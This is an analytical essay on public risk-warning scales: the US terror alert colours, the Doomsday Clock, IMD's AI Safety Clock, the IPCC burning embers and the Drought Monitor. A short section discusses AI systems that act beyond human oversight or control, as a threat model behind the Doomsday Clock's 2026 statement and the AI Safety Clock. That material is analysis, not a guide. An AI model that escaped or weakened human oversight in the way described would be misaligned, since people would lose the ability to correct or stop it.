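The record only partly fits this explanation. Officials ended each of the five nationwide orange alerts within 30 days, so they could lower the level when a particular threat had passed. But they never lowered it below yellow, and they left airlines at orange for more than four years. Bush's order had described the nation as at risk "for the foreseeable future", which made it awkward to declare a low risk and so made the two levels below yellow useless from the start.

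The task force proposed cutting the scale to three levels, with "guarded" as the normal state. Any higher level would end automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Seven years after the scale began, members still had to ask for written criteria. They also wanted narrower alerts, practical advice for the public, and an explanation afterwards of what had happened to the threat.

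Half of them wanted to keep and reform the colours, which they thought were clear and powerful, and half thought the scale had lost too much credibility. Participants in the Homeland Security Advisory Council meeting that received their report seemed unsure of the current alert levels, according to the minutes (*Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*). One council member believed that New York and Washington had been at a "permanent orange" since 2001. Webster replied that he thought most of the country was at yellow and aviation at orange. The confusion was understandable, because New York City had at times set its own level at orange while the state around it was at yellow.

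### A better tool for officials than for the public

The task force was much more positive about how officials used the system. It found that the colours had worked "reasonably well" for governments, emergency services and companies, thousands of which had planned protective measures for each level. It considered this planning the system's main success. Shapiro and Cohen, who thought the scale had failed as a public alert, agreed that it had given officials a common language. Of the 43 states and territories that answered GAO, 42 followed the federal scale, an equivalent of their own, or both.

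There is also some evidence that officials acted on it. In the December 2003 alert, 35 of 40 states strengthened their existing security measures, added new ones or did a mixture, while the other five mostly left theirs unchanged. But only eight states said DHS had asked them whether the measures worked. The red-alert exercises showed that neighbours' plans for each colour were not always compatible. New Jersey had once threatened to close its borders in a red alert, yet its security progress report for 2004–05 mentions the system only once, in passing.

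The task force included governors, mayors and police chiefs, who were well placed to know whether the scale had helped them plan. Their praise is weaker evidence that the plans would have stopped an attack. It also does not justify showing the colours to the public, since officials can coordinate using a scale that only they see.

### From a constant alert to almost none

Napolitano announced in January 2011 that the colour-coded alerts would end. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said they had taught Americans "to be scared, not prepared", as quoted in Federal News Network's *DHS rethinks the terror alert system it never used*. The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded system that April.

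The new system has two levels, and no level is in force between alerts. "Elevated" had been the country's usual level for nine years, but it is now used only for a credible threat whose time and place are still uncertain. An "imminent" alert warns of a credible, specific threat in the very near term, or an attack already under way. DHS promised to explain each threat in more detail and to alert only the people it might affect. According to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, each alert has an end date, which the Secretary can extend.

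By December 2015, DHS had still issued no alerts because the threshold was so high, according to AMWA, an association of water utilities. DHS did not issue one even during the hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013, and it appears to have issued none since 2015.

DHS had left itself no way to tell the public about a general danger, so on 16 December 2015 it added the "bulletin", which describes broad trends in terrorism and doesn't require a specific threat. Bulletins soon came to resemble the old yellow level. When DHS replaced its June bulletin in November 2016, it explained in the new one that its basic assessment hadn't changed. In June 2022 DHS issued its sixth bulletin in eighteen months, which a trade magazine wrongly called an alert in its headline, *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (Security Magazine, 2022).

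Unlike the colours, bulletins expire. One lapsed on 24 November 2023, and according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025), DHS didn't issue another until 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran. That one expired three months later.

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, DHS did not immediately issue an alert, whereas in 2003 the government had put the whole country on orange at the start of a war. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) criticised the department's silence on the second day of the war, when retaliation seemed likely. A bill to modernise the alert system had already gone to a House committee in February 2026 (PolicySoup, *Modernizing and Improving the National Terrorism Advisory System Act of 2026*).

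## What does the Doomsday Clock measure?

Each January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine based in Chicago, announces how close the world is to midnight on its Doomsday Clock. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe caused by humans. The Bulletin is a non-profit organisation with no official powers, so a change in the Clock triggers no official response. The Clock is about half a century older than the WHO pandemic phases and the American colour-coded terror alerts. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

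### From a magazine cover to a board of experts

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. When they turned it from a newsletter into a magazine in June 1947, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, designed the cover. According to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, she first thought of using the symbol for uranium. She drew a clock instead and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", as quoted in the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. She chose the first setting for the cover's layout, and it didn't reflect any estimate of danger.

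The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hands in 1949. He consulted colleagues but made every decision himself until he died in 1973, when the board of directors took over. In 2008 the Bulletin restructured that board and gave the job to a new Science and Security Board, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board*. Its members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies. The Hoya's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists speak at Doomsday Clock town hall* reports that they meet twice a year and consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

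The Bulletin has moved the Clock 27 times, eight times back and nineteen times forward. These are the main settings:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The look of the cover |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet nuclear test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-total breakdown of US–Soviet talks |
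| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test; climate change counted for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions, climate change and disinformation |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of arms control, climate change and information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
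| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and "failure of leadership" |

The 1991 setting was off the scale, because Langsdorf's dial showed only the last fifteen minutes before midnight. In the Bulletin's *A new era* (1991), co-founder John Simpson recalls that nobody had expected to need more in their lifetimes. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to cut their long-range weapons, and President George H.W. Bush had just announced the withdrawal of thousands of shorter-range ones. Board members disagreed at first about how far back to move the clock in response, but they settled on seven minutes, the largest move ever.

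By 2018 the board had the opposite problem, because at two minutes to midnight it could move the Clock forward only one more whole minute without reaching midnight. It had already used a half-minute in 2017, and in January 2020 it began counting in seconds. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) attributes the switch to seconds to rapid global changes, but the board had also nearly run out of whole minutes.

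### AI in the 2026 statement

The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. The board warned that AI could help people design pathogens that humans have no effective defence against. It also expected AI to spread disinformation that would hinder action on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The board criticised the Trump administration for revoking an order on AI safety, and asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly its use in controlling nuclear weapons.

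A companion text, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), gives more detail on nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said a human would always make the final decision to use them, but AI might become part of the systems that support that decision. The board thought relying too heavily on such opaque systems could be dangerous even with a human in charge. This is the closest either text comes to discussing gradual disempowerment, since a person could keep formal authority while AI did more of the judging. Neither text discusses AI systems that their operators can no longer control.

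It is also impossible to tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI. In September 2026, when the Clock was still at 85 seconds, board chair Daniel Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom, according to 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026).

### What is a second worth?

The Doomsday Clock reflects board members' judgment of whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, told The Walrus in 2022 that no computer produces the time. In an interview reprinted in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), she said board members have to "set aside all nuance" and decide whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

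The board therefore answers a question with three possible answers and publishes the result in seconds. The Bulletin has no published criteria for how much worse the world must get to lose one second, or four. In the same interview, though, Bronson said the Clock represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe. If so, it should be possible to work out how much the likelihood rose in January 2026. Here are three invented rules for converting the time on the Clock into an annual chance of catastrophe:

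| Invented rule | 89 seconds | 85 seconds | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance rises evenly from 0% at 15 minutes to 100% at midnight | 90.1% | 90.6% | 0.4 |
| The chance is 0.1% at 17 minutes and doubles whenever the remaining time halves | 1.15% | 1.20% | 0.05 |
| The chance is 0.1% at 17 minutes and quadruples whenever the remaining time halves | 13.1% | 14.4% | 1.3 |

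The even rise is implausible, because the world would almost certainly not have survived the past few years at those odds. The doubling and quadrupling rules both put every setting since 1947 in the right order, but their estimates for the 2026 move differ by a factor of more than twenty. Nothing the Bulletin has published gives a reason to prefer either rule, and the 0.1% is made up too. The four-second move shows only that the board thought things had got worse, so nobody could use it in the cost-loss rule, which needs a probability.

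The board also has to combine dangers that have little in common in a single time. Suppose a new treaty halved the risk of nuclear war in the same year that a laboratory created a dangerous new organism. The board might reasonably leave the Clock unchanged, and anyone who saw only the time would miss both developments. In 2016 Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, called the Clock's contents a "grab bag of threats" that could induce paralysis.

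Changing which risks the Clock covers also makes old and new settings hard to compare. In 2007 the board moved the Clock from seven minutes to five, partly because of North Korea's nuclear test, and counted climate change for the first time. Nobody can separate the effect of adding climate change from changes in the risks the Clock already covered. By contrast, when CDC changed the measure behind its county map in 2022, it published both measures so that people could separate the effect of the switch from changes in the epidemic.

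### The missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even, as the science writer Tom Chivers recounts in UnHerd's *It’s time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020). If the risk in an ordinary year is 1%, the illustrative figure that Tetlock and colleagues used, the crisis by his estimate carried as much risk as 40 to 69 ordinary years. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis and next moved in 1963, back to twelve.

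The Bulletin had a good practical excuse, because the crisis was over within days, too quickly for a magazine to respond. Chivers concedes this although he dislikes the Clock, and adds that some of the danger was secret. The public learned only years later that a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Bronson explains in The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'* that by the time the Bulletin reconsidered the Clock, the fright had pushed both governments into serious arms control.

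The Bulletin's defenders also argue from principle. Rabinowitch wrote that he meant the Clock to reflect basic changes in the continuous danger of the nuclear age, not the ups and downs of international politics. SJ Beard, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, goes further in *How to read the Doomsday Clock* (2022), arguing that the Clock shows how well humanity is responding to the risk rather than how big the risk is. On this view, a crisis is a fluctuation, while the weapons and the weak institutions around them are the lasting problem.

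Beard's reading fits the history fairly well. Five of the eight backward moves followed the signing of a major arms treaty. It also fits how the board judges climate change. Robert Socolow, a board member, has explained that the board looks more at the world's capacity to respond than at the level of carbon dioxide, according to The Hoya.

But the Bulletin doesn't consistently treat the Clock this way. In 2020 it described the international security situation as more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War". That is a claim about danger, and 1962 is an obvious counterexample. The board's reasons for the 2026 setting included fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which lasted 88 hours, according to the Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026). If a four-day crisis can be a reason to move the Clock forward eight months later, it is hard to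 argue that the board ignores crises on principle.

The Clock is best understood as a group of experts' yearly opinion on whether leaders are handling man-made dangers better or worse than before. That opinion is worth knowing, but a time in seconds is an odd way to express it.

### Running out of seconds

The Bulletin last moved the Clock back in 2010 and has moved it forward eight times since. The moves after 2018 were 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds. The 1991 move was 420 seconds, 105 times as large as the one in 2026. The board can always make a smaller move, so the Clock never has to reach midnight. But smaller moves make it harder to show that one bad year was much worse than another, so in practice the Clock is saturated even with 85 seconds left.

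When the board moved the Clock by one second in 2025, it argued that people should take even a move that small as a sign of extreme danger, because the world was already so close to catastrophe. By that argument, the size of the move hardly matters.

The journalist James Ball thinks the Clock has always had this problem. *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* (Ball, 2023) compares it to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, because the hands have never been further than 17 minutes from midnight. This comparison exaggerates because the original dial covered a quarter of an hour rather than a whole day, and the hands have used nearly all of it. His complaint about a permanent red alert is much fairer for the years since 2018.

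### A metaphor that gets attention

The Bulletin's main reply to complaints about method is that the Clock isn't a measuring instrument. The questions and answers on its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* call the Clock a metaphor, and its current chief executive, Alexandra Bell, describes it as "a call to action" in UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Bronson thought it worked because it was simple and blunt, and gave people put off by science something to talk about. Some parents wrote to her that it was scaring their children, and others wrote that they were grateful someone had acknowledged how badly things were going.

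This is a reasonable defence of having a clock, but a weaker defence of setting it to the nearest second. Chivers and Ball both object that the Bulletin's name makes a publicity device look like a scientific assessment. The Bulletin could avoid much of this criticism by publishing "better", "worse" or "unchanged" for each danger alongside the time.

The Clock makes headlines around the world every January and appears in songs by Iron Maiden and The Who and in the graphic novel *Watchmen*. But there is very little research on whether it changes attitudes or policy. The Bulletin credits public opposition in Western Europe with inspiring the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which suggests that public pressure can matter, but not that the Clock helped to create it. Ball's claim that frightening people without giving them hope hinders action is also untested for the Clock. An inexpensive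 first test would be to ask the same people the same questions before and after a January announcement.

### A clock for AI

In September 2024 the Swiss business school IMD launched the AI Safety Clock, openly borrowing the Bulletin's design. Midnight is when "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, could cause significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. In September 2025 IMD (2025) moved it forward four minutes, its largest step so far, to 20 minutes. On 16 March 2026 IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes, where it still stood in early September.

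IMD explains more about its method than the Bulletin does. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the team assesses how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how far it can affect the physical world, and whether regulation is keeping up. The team tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a dashboard, and adds its own research and expert opinion. Because the clock covers only one kind of danger, its movements are easier to interpret than the Doomsday Clock's.

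But the dashboard is proprietary, and IMD gives no weights or thresholds for turning this news into minutes. The number of feeds shows how much information IMD collects, not what that information implies. IMD's reasons for the March move included four flagship models released within 25 days, the spread of AI agents in office software, and the Pentagon's push for military AI. These mostly show how capable AI is and how widely people use it. They are weaker evidence about whether people can still oversee or stop it, which is what midnight is supposed to represent.

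IMD also named developments that might move the clock next, such as AI agents running continuously across several organisations with little human oversight. These would be useful triggers if IMD stated how many organisations and how little oversight. Michael Wade, who leads the project, says good regulation could slow or reverse the clock. So far it has only moved forward, and it will probably keep doing so if progress in AI moves it towards midnight, because AI rarely becomes less capable.

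People who take a clock face literally may also try to work out when midnight will come. IMD's clock moved eleven minutes in its first eighteen months, and at that rate it would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028. That date is meaningless, because IMD does not claim to predict anything and compares forecasting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery without knowing whether a ticket exists.

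## How do the IPCC's burning embers turn expert judgement into colours?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Since 2001 its reports have included coloured bars, known as "burning embers", that show how serious the risks become as the planet warms. The colours now run from white through yellow and red to purple. Like the Doomsday Clock, the embers depend on the judgement of a small group of experts. Unlike the Clock's board, which judges the present, these experts judge the risks across a range of temperatures, most of which the world hasn't reached.

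### Five bars and four colours

The main figure has one bar for each of five "reasons for concern". "Unique and threatened systems" are confined to small areas, and include coral reefs, mountain glaciers, and the Arctic and its Indigenous peoples. "Extreme weather events" covers harm from heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfires and coastal flooding. "Distribution of impacts" covers harm that falls more heavily on some groups than others, and "global aggregate impacts" covers worldwide totals of harm, such as money, lives or species lost. "Large-scale singular events" are abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

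White means scientists have detected no impact that they can attribute to climate change. Yellow, or "moderate" risk, means they have, with at least medium confidence. Red, or "high" risk, means severe and widespread impacts. Purple, or "very high" risk, means the harm is also largely irreversible or the hazard persists, and people or ecosystems have little ability to adapt. These definitions are less circular than those of the American terror alerts, but experts still have to decide what counts as severe.

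*Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, gives the temperatures behind the most recent full set of bars, from the IPCC's sixth assessment in 2022. The table shows the experts' best estimate of where each risk level begins, with their range in brackets, in degrees Celsius above the 1850–1900 average.

| Reason for concern | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
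| Unique and threatened systems | 0.5 (0.4–0.7) | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) | 1.5 (1.2–2.0) |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5 (0.5–0.7) | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 2.0 (1.8–2.5) |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.8 (0.7–1.0) | 1.8 (1.5–2.0) | 3.0 (2.0–3.5) |
| Global aggregate impacts | 1.3 (1.0–1.5) | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 2.7 to 3.7 (2.5–4.5) |
| Large-scale singular events | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | No best estimate (2.5–4.0) |

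The bar for extreme weather is plain red at 1.5 degrees. The experts had high confidence that the change from moderate to high risk would be complete by then, and they didn't expect the change to very high risk to begin before 1.8 degrees. At 2 degrees the bar is halfway between red and purple, because 2.0 is their best estimate for the start of very high risk, though they had only medium confidence in it.

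To support these numbers, the IPCC reports that a heat extreme that used to occur once in 50 years becomes 13.9 times as likely at 2 degrees, or about once every three and a half years. The risk of crops failing in several of the world's main growing regions at once rises disproportionately between 1.5 and 2 degrees, which is why the range for very high risk begins at 1.8. The experts chose 1.8 and 2.0 after reading the studies, without a formula to derive the temperatures from the findings.

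The experts also had to choose between a narrower range and higher confidence. For the change from moderate to high risk, they set the upper end of the range at 1.5 degrees with high confidence, but would have set it at 1.3 degrees with medium confidence.

### Nine temperatures from each expert

The IPCC chose these temperatures through expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine specialists' judgements. It borrowed from two established methods. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, see each other's answers, and revise their own. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a small group discusses its answers with a facilitator until the members agree.

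O'Neill and colleagues describe the process used in the sixth assessment. Three facilitators ran it, and each bar had its own team, usually of five to seven specialists. Each team first agreed which risks its bar covered and how much adaptation to assume. The facilitators then handed out definitions of the four risk levels, summaries of the damage already observed, and tables of published results matched to levels of warming. Experts could add papers that the tables had missed.

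The teams judged each risk by the size of the harm, its likelihood, its timing, and how well people or ecosystems could respond. Size included whether the harm was reversible and whether it could spread to other systems. The definitions had no numerical cut-offs, so two experts could agree on the facts about coral reefs and still disagree about when the risk became high.

Each expert then filled in a form alone, giving three temperatures for each of the three changes of level: the lowest plausible, the highest plausible, and a best estimate that the true value was equally likely to be above or below. They gave each of the nine temperatures a confidence rating and, if possible, reasons and references. In IPCC usage, high confidence means that the evidence is robust and the experts largely agree.

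The facilitators removed the names and sent the results back to the team. The experts then explained their choices in an online meeting, where they were not anonymous, and tried to settle on values that a "rational impartial observer" would accept after hearing everyone. The process took about four to six weeks. Other chapter authors then reviewed the results and changed none of the temperatures.

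Two of the teams could not fully agree. The experts on global aggregate impacts gave a range of 2.7 to 3.7 degrees as their best estimate for very high risk, and the midpoint, 3.2, was entered into the drawing software. The experts on large-scale singular events gave no best estimate for very high risk. Both bars still turn smoothly from red to purple, so a reader would have to check the table to learn of the disagreement.

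The facilitators were also less independent than they might have been. All three belonged to the team that wrote the chapter, and one, Rachel Warren, is listed in three of the five expert teams and led one. *Burning Embers*, a 2020 review of the method by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, had recommended a moderator who was neither a chapter author nor a participant.

### The missing figure of 2007

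The embers began as an attempt to help governments interpret the UN climate convention of 1992, in which they had agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. What counts as dangerous depends partly on people's values. The IPCC's third assessment concluded that no single measure, such as economic loss, could capture everything that mattered. Early drafts had three reasons for concern, and extreme weather and the distribution of impacts were added later. The embers would show how each risk grew with temperature and leave governments to decide how much risk was too much.

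The IPCC authors chose the colours of a traffic light but left out green, because it would have suggested that some warming was safe. According to Zommers and colleagues, the authors agreed on the levels at their meetings and in response to reviewers, without a systematic procedure or a record of how they had decided. They also worked in broad temperature bands, such as 2 to 3 degrees, so the colours were less precise than they looked.

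The fourth assessment, in 2007, updated the five judgements in words but did not include the updated figure, although early drafts had left a space for it. The embers caused considerable debate during drafting. Some people argued that both the choice of the five concerns and the matching of risk levels to temperatures relied too much on expert judgement. Zommers and colleagues do not say that this was why the figure was left out. The updated figure came out in a peer-reviewed journal in 2009.

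Without the figure, the report still relied on judgement. Governments had approved the updated conclusions in its summary after three rounds of review, and those conclusions were as much a matter of opinion as the colours. Critics may have objected more to the figure because it was easier to notice and because a coloured bar looks like a measurement.

The figure returned in the fifth assessment in 2014, with confidence ratings and purple as a new top level. It was also based partly on 102 "key risks" that specialists had identified elsewhere in the report. From 2018 the IPCC published the temperatures behind each bar, which earlier readers could only estimate from the picture.

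Two special reports in 2019 then tried different ways of making the judgements more systematic. For the report on land, eight authors reviewed more than 300 articles and agreed numerical thresholds. For example, they counted a risk as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land. They gave two rounds of anonymous estimates before discussing them. For the bar on the stability of food supplies, their estimates for two of the transitions between risk levels drew closer together in the second round, but those for the transition from moderate to high risk hardly changed.

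For the report on oceans and ice, the authors scored four kinds of coast on nine factors, such as flooding, erosion and the density of buildings. They subtracted points for protective measures and converted the totals into colours. This made each colour easier to trace, but the process had no anonymous rounds, and somebody still had to choose the scores. For its five main bars, the sixth assessment followed the land report's procedure but not that report's numerical thresholds.

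### Why the colours moved down

Successive reports have generally put the same level of risk at a lower temperature. Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison in which the midpoint between moderate and high risk, averaged across the five concerns, fell from 2.85 degrees in the third assessment to 1.5 in the fourth. The largest change was for large-scale singular events, whose threshold for high risk dropped from about 5.5 degrees in the 2001 report to below 2 degrees in the 2018 special report.

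The IPCC later lowered the risk thresholds on the bar for unique and threatened systems. It put the start of high risk at about 1.6 degrees of warming in 2014, 1.5 in 2018 and 0.9 in 2022. The start of very high risk fell from about 2.6 degrees in 2014 to 1.5 in 2022.

New evidence explains some of these changes well. The fifth assessment lowered the threshold for singular events mainly because of research on the last warm period between ice ages, when ice sheets shrank although the world was no more than 2 degrees warmer than before industrialisation. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of instability. For unique systems, the IPCC points to coral reefs. In 2015 and 2016, half of the shallow-water coral in the northern and central parts of the Great Barrier Reef died, and by 2018 the number of new corals had dropped to 11% of its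 long-term average. A threshold of 1.5 degrees was hard to defend when this damage had occurred at about 0.9 degrees of warming.

Changes in definition explain much less of the fall, and some raised the temperatures instead. Since 2014, "moderate" risk has required impacts that scientists can attribute to climate change, a stricter test than the one used in 2001. Zommers and colleagues think this is probably one reason the risk from extreme weather appeared at slightly higher temperatures in the fifth assessment than in the fourth. Because the 2001 temperature bands were broad, small differences from later reports mean little, but the width of the bands can't account for a fall of more than 3 degrees.

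Scientists have also revised their estimates of how much the world has already warmed. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, collected the data behind all the embers since 2001 and checked how much this affected the thresholds. Between the fifth and sixth assessments, the revision would have raised the older thresholds by only 0.08 degrees, whereas several thresholds actually changed by about 1 degree.

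The choice of experts is harder to rule out. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in the fourth assessment had worked on the same chapter in the third, and the average threshold dropped by 1.35 degrees between those reports. The new authors had new studies to read, but they may also have been more easily alarmed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a new panel the literature available in 2001 and see whether the panel reproduced the old colours. Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the movement to better science, but they did not try to analyse the causes fully, and several of them had worked on the embers.

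Marbaix and colleagues offer a partial check based on 121 bars for particular risks and regions, excluding the five main bars. Many different groups of authors produced these between 2018 and 2022. The typical regional risk went from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2 degrees, and the typical global one between 1.5 and 2.3. The main bars are similar, with the change between 1.5 and 2 degrees for the distribution of impacts and between 1.5 and 2.5 for aggregate impacts. Some of this agreement may be chance, and the groups shared literature and sometimes members, but the main bars don't look like the work of five unusually pessimistic teams. The check covers only recent reports, so the large drop after 2001 could still be partly due to the change of authors.

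### Objections to the colours

The most common complaint is still that the embers are subjective. Formal elicitation makes it harder for one forceful person to dominate and easier for outsiders to see how a group reached its answer, but it doesn't make the answer objective. In the sixth assessment, the experts came from the IPCC's own author teams, and Zommers and colleagues warn that groups with similar backgrounds are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. Publishing the spread of individual estimates would help more than publishing a consensus, because readers could see how much the experts disagreed.

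Formal methods can also reduce coverage. A draft of the chapter on Central and South America had embers, but the final version doesn't, because of difficulties with the elicitation procedure. Asia has no regional embers either. Marbaix and colleagues stress that a missing ember doesn't mean a lower risk, and many of the countries without one are highly vulnerable.

Critics also ask how much adaptation the bars assume. Before 2019 the IPCC usually included adaptation only implicitly, to the extent that the underlying studies did. The five main bars of 2022 assume little or no adaptation beyond today's, which makes their meaning clearer but leaves out what people could do to protect themselves. Marbaix and colleagues found that the typical risk to human systems and the services ecosystems provide at 2 degrees of warming was high without strong adaptation and moderate with it.

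However, only 29 of the separate risks in their database, just over a quarter, have bars for more than one level of adaptation. The levels aren't always comparable either. Some authors inferred strong adaptation from an imagined future with effective government and slow population growth. Fewer people would be in harm's way in such a future, so some of the lower risk shown in the bar may not be due to adaptation.

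Another problem is that the blended colours can mean two things. On the experts' form, the range expresses uncertainty about where a threshold lies. But the IPCC's text also describes a transition as beginning at one temperature and finishing at another, which suggests that the risk itself rises gradually. Marbaix and colleagues read the colours in this second way when they give a half-blended colour a value halfway between two levels. At 2 degrees, the extreme-weather bar could therefore mean that the risk is partway between high and very high, or that it is equally likely to be either. A solid line for the best estimate, with a separate mark for the range, would make clear which meaning is intended.

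To average the bars, Marbaix and colleagues had to number the levels from 0 to 3, which has the same drawback as averaging hurricane categories. They acknowledge this and suggest relying more on the median. They also point out that a bar can't show a risk getting worse within a level. By 2 to 2.5 degrees of warming, about a tenth of the bars have reached the top of the scale, so the embers also saturate, though only for warming that hasn't happened yet.

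### No one has to raise the level

Unlike the other scales, the embers tie each level of risk to global temperature, which scientists measure anyway, and don't specify the current level. Anyone who knows the current temperature can read it off. Warming averaged about 1.2 degrees in the decade to 2023. On the 2022 bars, that puts extreme weather at the best estimate for the start of high risk. Unique systems are at high risk and about to begin the change to very high. Large-scale singular events and the distribution of impacts are at moderate risk, and global aggregate impacts are still between undetectable and moderate.

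Nobody had to declare any of this, so no government could plead for a delay, as several did before WHO moved to phase 6, and no official has to take the blame for lowering the level. The US Drought Monitor combines measurements with judgement every week. The IPCC's experts make their judgements once every several years, and for most of the scale they do so before anyone knows when the world will reach a given temperature.

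The IPCC's experts can still change today's risk level by moving a threshold. In 2018, when the world had warmed by about 1 degree, the IPCC put the start of high risk for unique systems at 1.5 degrees. Four years later it put the start at 0.9, which the world had already passed. Between the two diagrams, the colour at roughly the same temperature changed from yellowish to red, much as American counties changed colour overnight when CDC changed its measure. But the IPCC printed the old and new embers side by side in its 2023 synthesis report, so readers could see that the thresholds had moved.

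The design also needs a suitable measure. The 2001 report used global temperature because many studies of climate damage could be related to it, and because it could be related to the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Other embers use sea level, carbon dioxide or the area of land planted with energy crops. Any single measure loses information. For example, two degrees of warming over 50 years is harder to adapt to than two degrees over 200 years, but both have the same colour.

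Embers would also be a poor guide if the temperature fell. The IPCC's experts did not explicitly consider a world that warms past a given temperature and then cools, because there was too little research on it. If warming reached 2 degrees and later returned to 1.2, the bar for unique systems would go back from purple to red, but the species that had died out would still be extinct.

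## How much judgement should a scale contain?

The US Drought Monitor, a map that grades drought in every part of the United States, needs new expert judgements every week, far more often than the IPCC's embers do. The National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln has produced it since 1999 with NOAA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Instruments and computer models supply most of the evidence, but one person decides where to draw the lines. Federal payments to ranchers depend on where those lines fall, so many people have reason to ask whether a formula would draw them better.

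### Five categories and a weekly deadline

The map has four categories of drought, D1 to D4, plus D0 for places that are abnormally dry and may be entering or leaving drought. The U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification* defines them by percentiles, which show how unusual the dryness is for that place and season. A reading at the 4th percentile is drier than about 96% of comparable past readings. The typical effects below come from an older version of the scheme, U.S. Drought Monitor (2017).

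| Category | Percentile range | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| D0, abnormally dry | 20 to 30 | Slower planting and growth |
| D1, moderate | 10 to 20 | Some crop damage; requests to save water |
| D2, severe | 5 to 10 | Crop or pasture losses likely; water restrictions |
| D3, extreme | 2 to 5 | Major crop and pasture losses |
| D4, exceptional | 0 to 2 | Exceptional losses; water emergencies |

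Because the percentiles are local, D3 can describe a month in Louisiana that would be a wet one in Nevada.

The main indicators are rainfall, soil moisture, streamflow and several drought indices. The Standardized Precipitation Index shows how far rainfall over a chosen period departs from the local norm. The Palmer index also accounts for temperature and how much water the soil can hold. Authors add other indicators where they matter, such as mountain snow in the West. Richard Heim, an author at NOAA, says there are "literally dozens".

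USDA's *Making the U.S. Drought Monitor* describes the weekly routine. On Monday the map's author starts from the previous week's version and downloads data from dozens of sites. The data cutoff is 8 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday. Between Monday morning and Wednesday afternoon the author normally sends three or four drafts to more than 450 local experts, revises the map after each round of comments, and then makes the final decisions alone. The map comes out on Thursday at 8:30 a.m. Authors usually serve two weeks before handing over to a colleague.

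The U.S. Drought Monitor never revises a published map, even when later data show it was wrong. By convention, an area can get worse by only one category a week, although it can improve faster after a major storm, according to the Monitor's *What is the USDM?*. The American terror alerts had the opposite bias, since officials found them easier to raise than to lower.

The local experts include state climatologists, National Weather Service staff and university farm advisers, according to Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026). They can notice things that the instruments miss. NPR's *There's a Lot at Stake in the Weekly U.S. Drought Map* (2018) describes how a Colorado climatologist named Bolinger asked farmers and ranchers for reports because she wanted more context than her data gave. One of them was putting in a wooden post and found the surface wet but the soil bone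 dry three inches down. She concluded that the recent rain had not been enough. The public can send in reports too, but authors don't change a category based on those alone.

### One county, three categories

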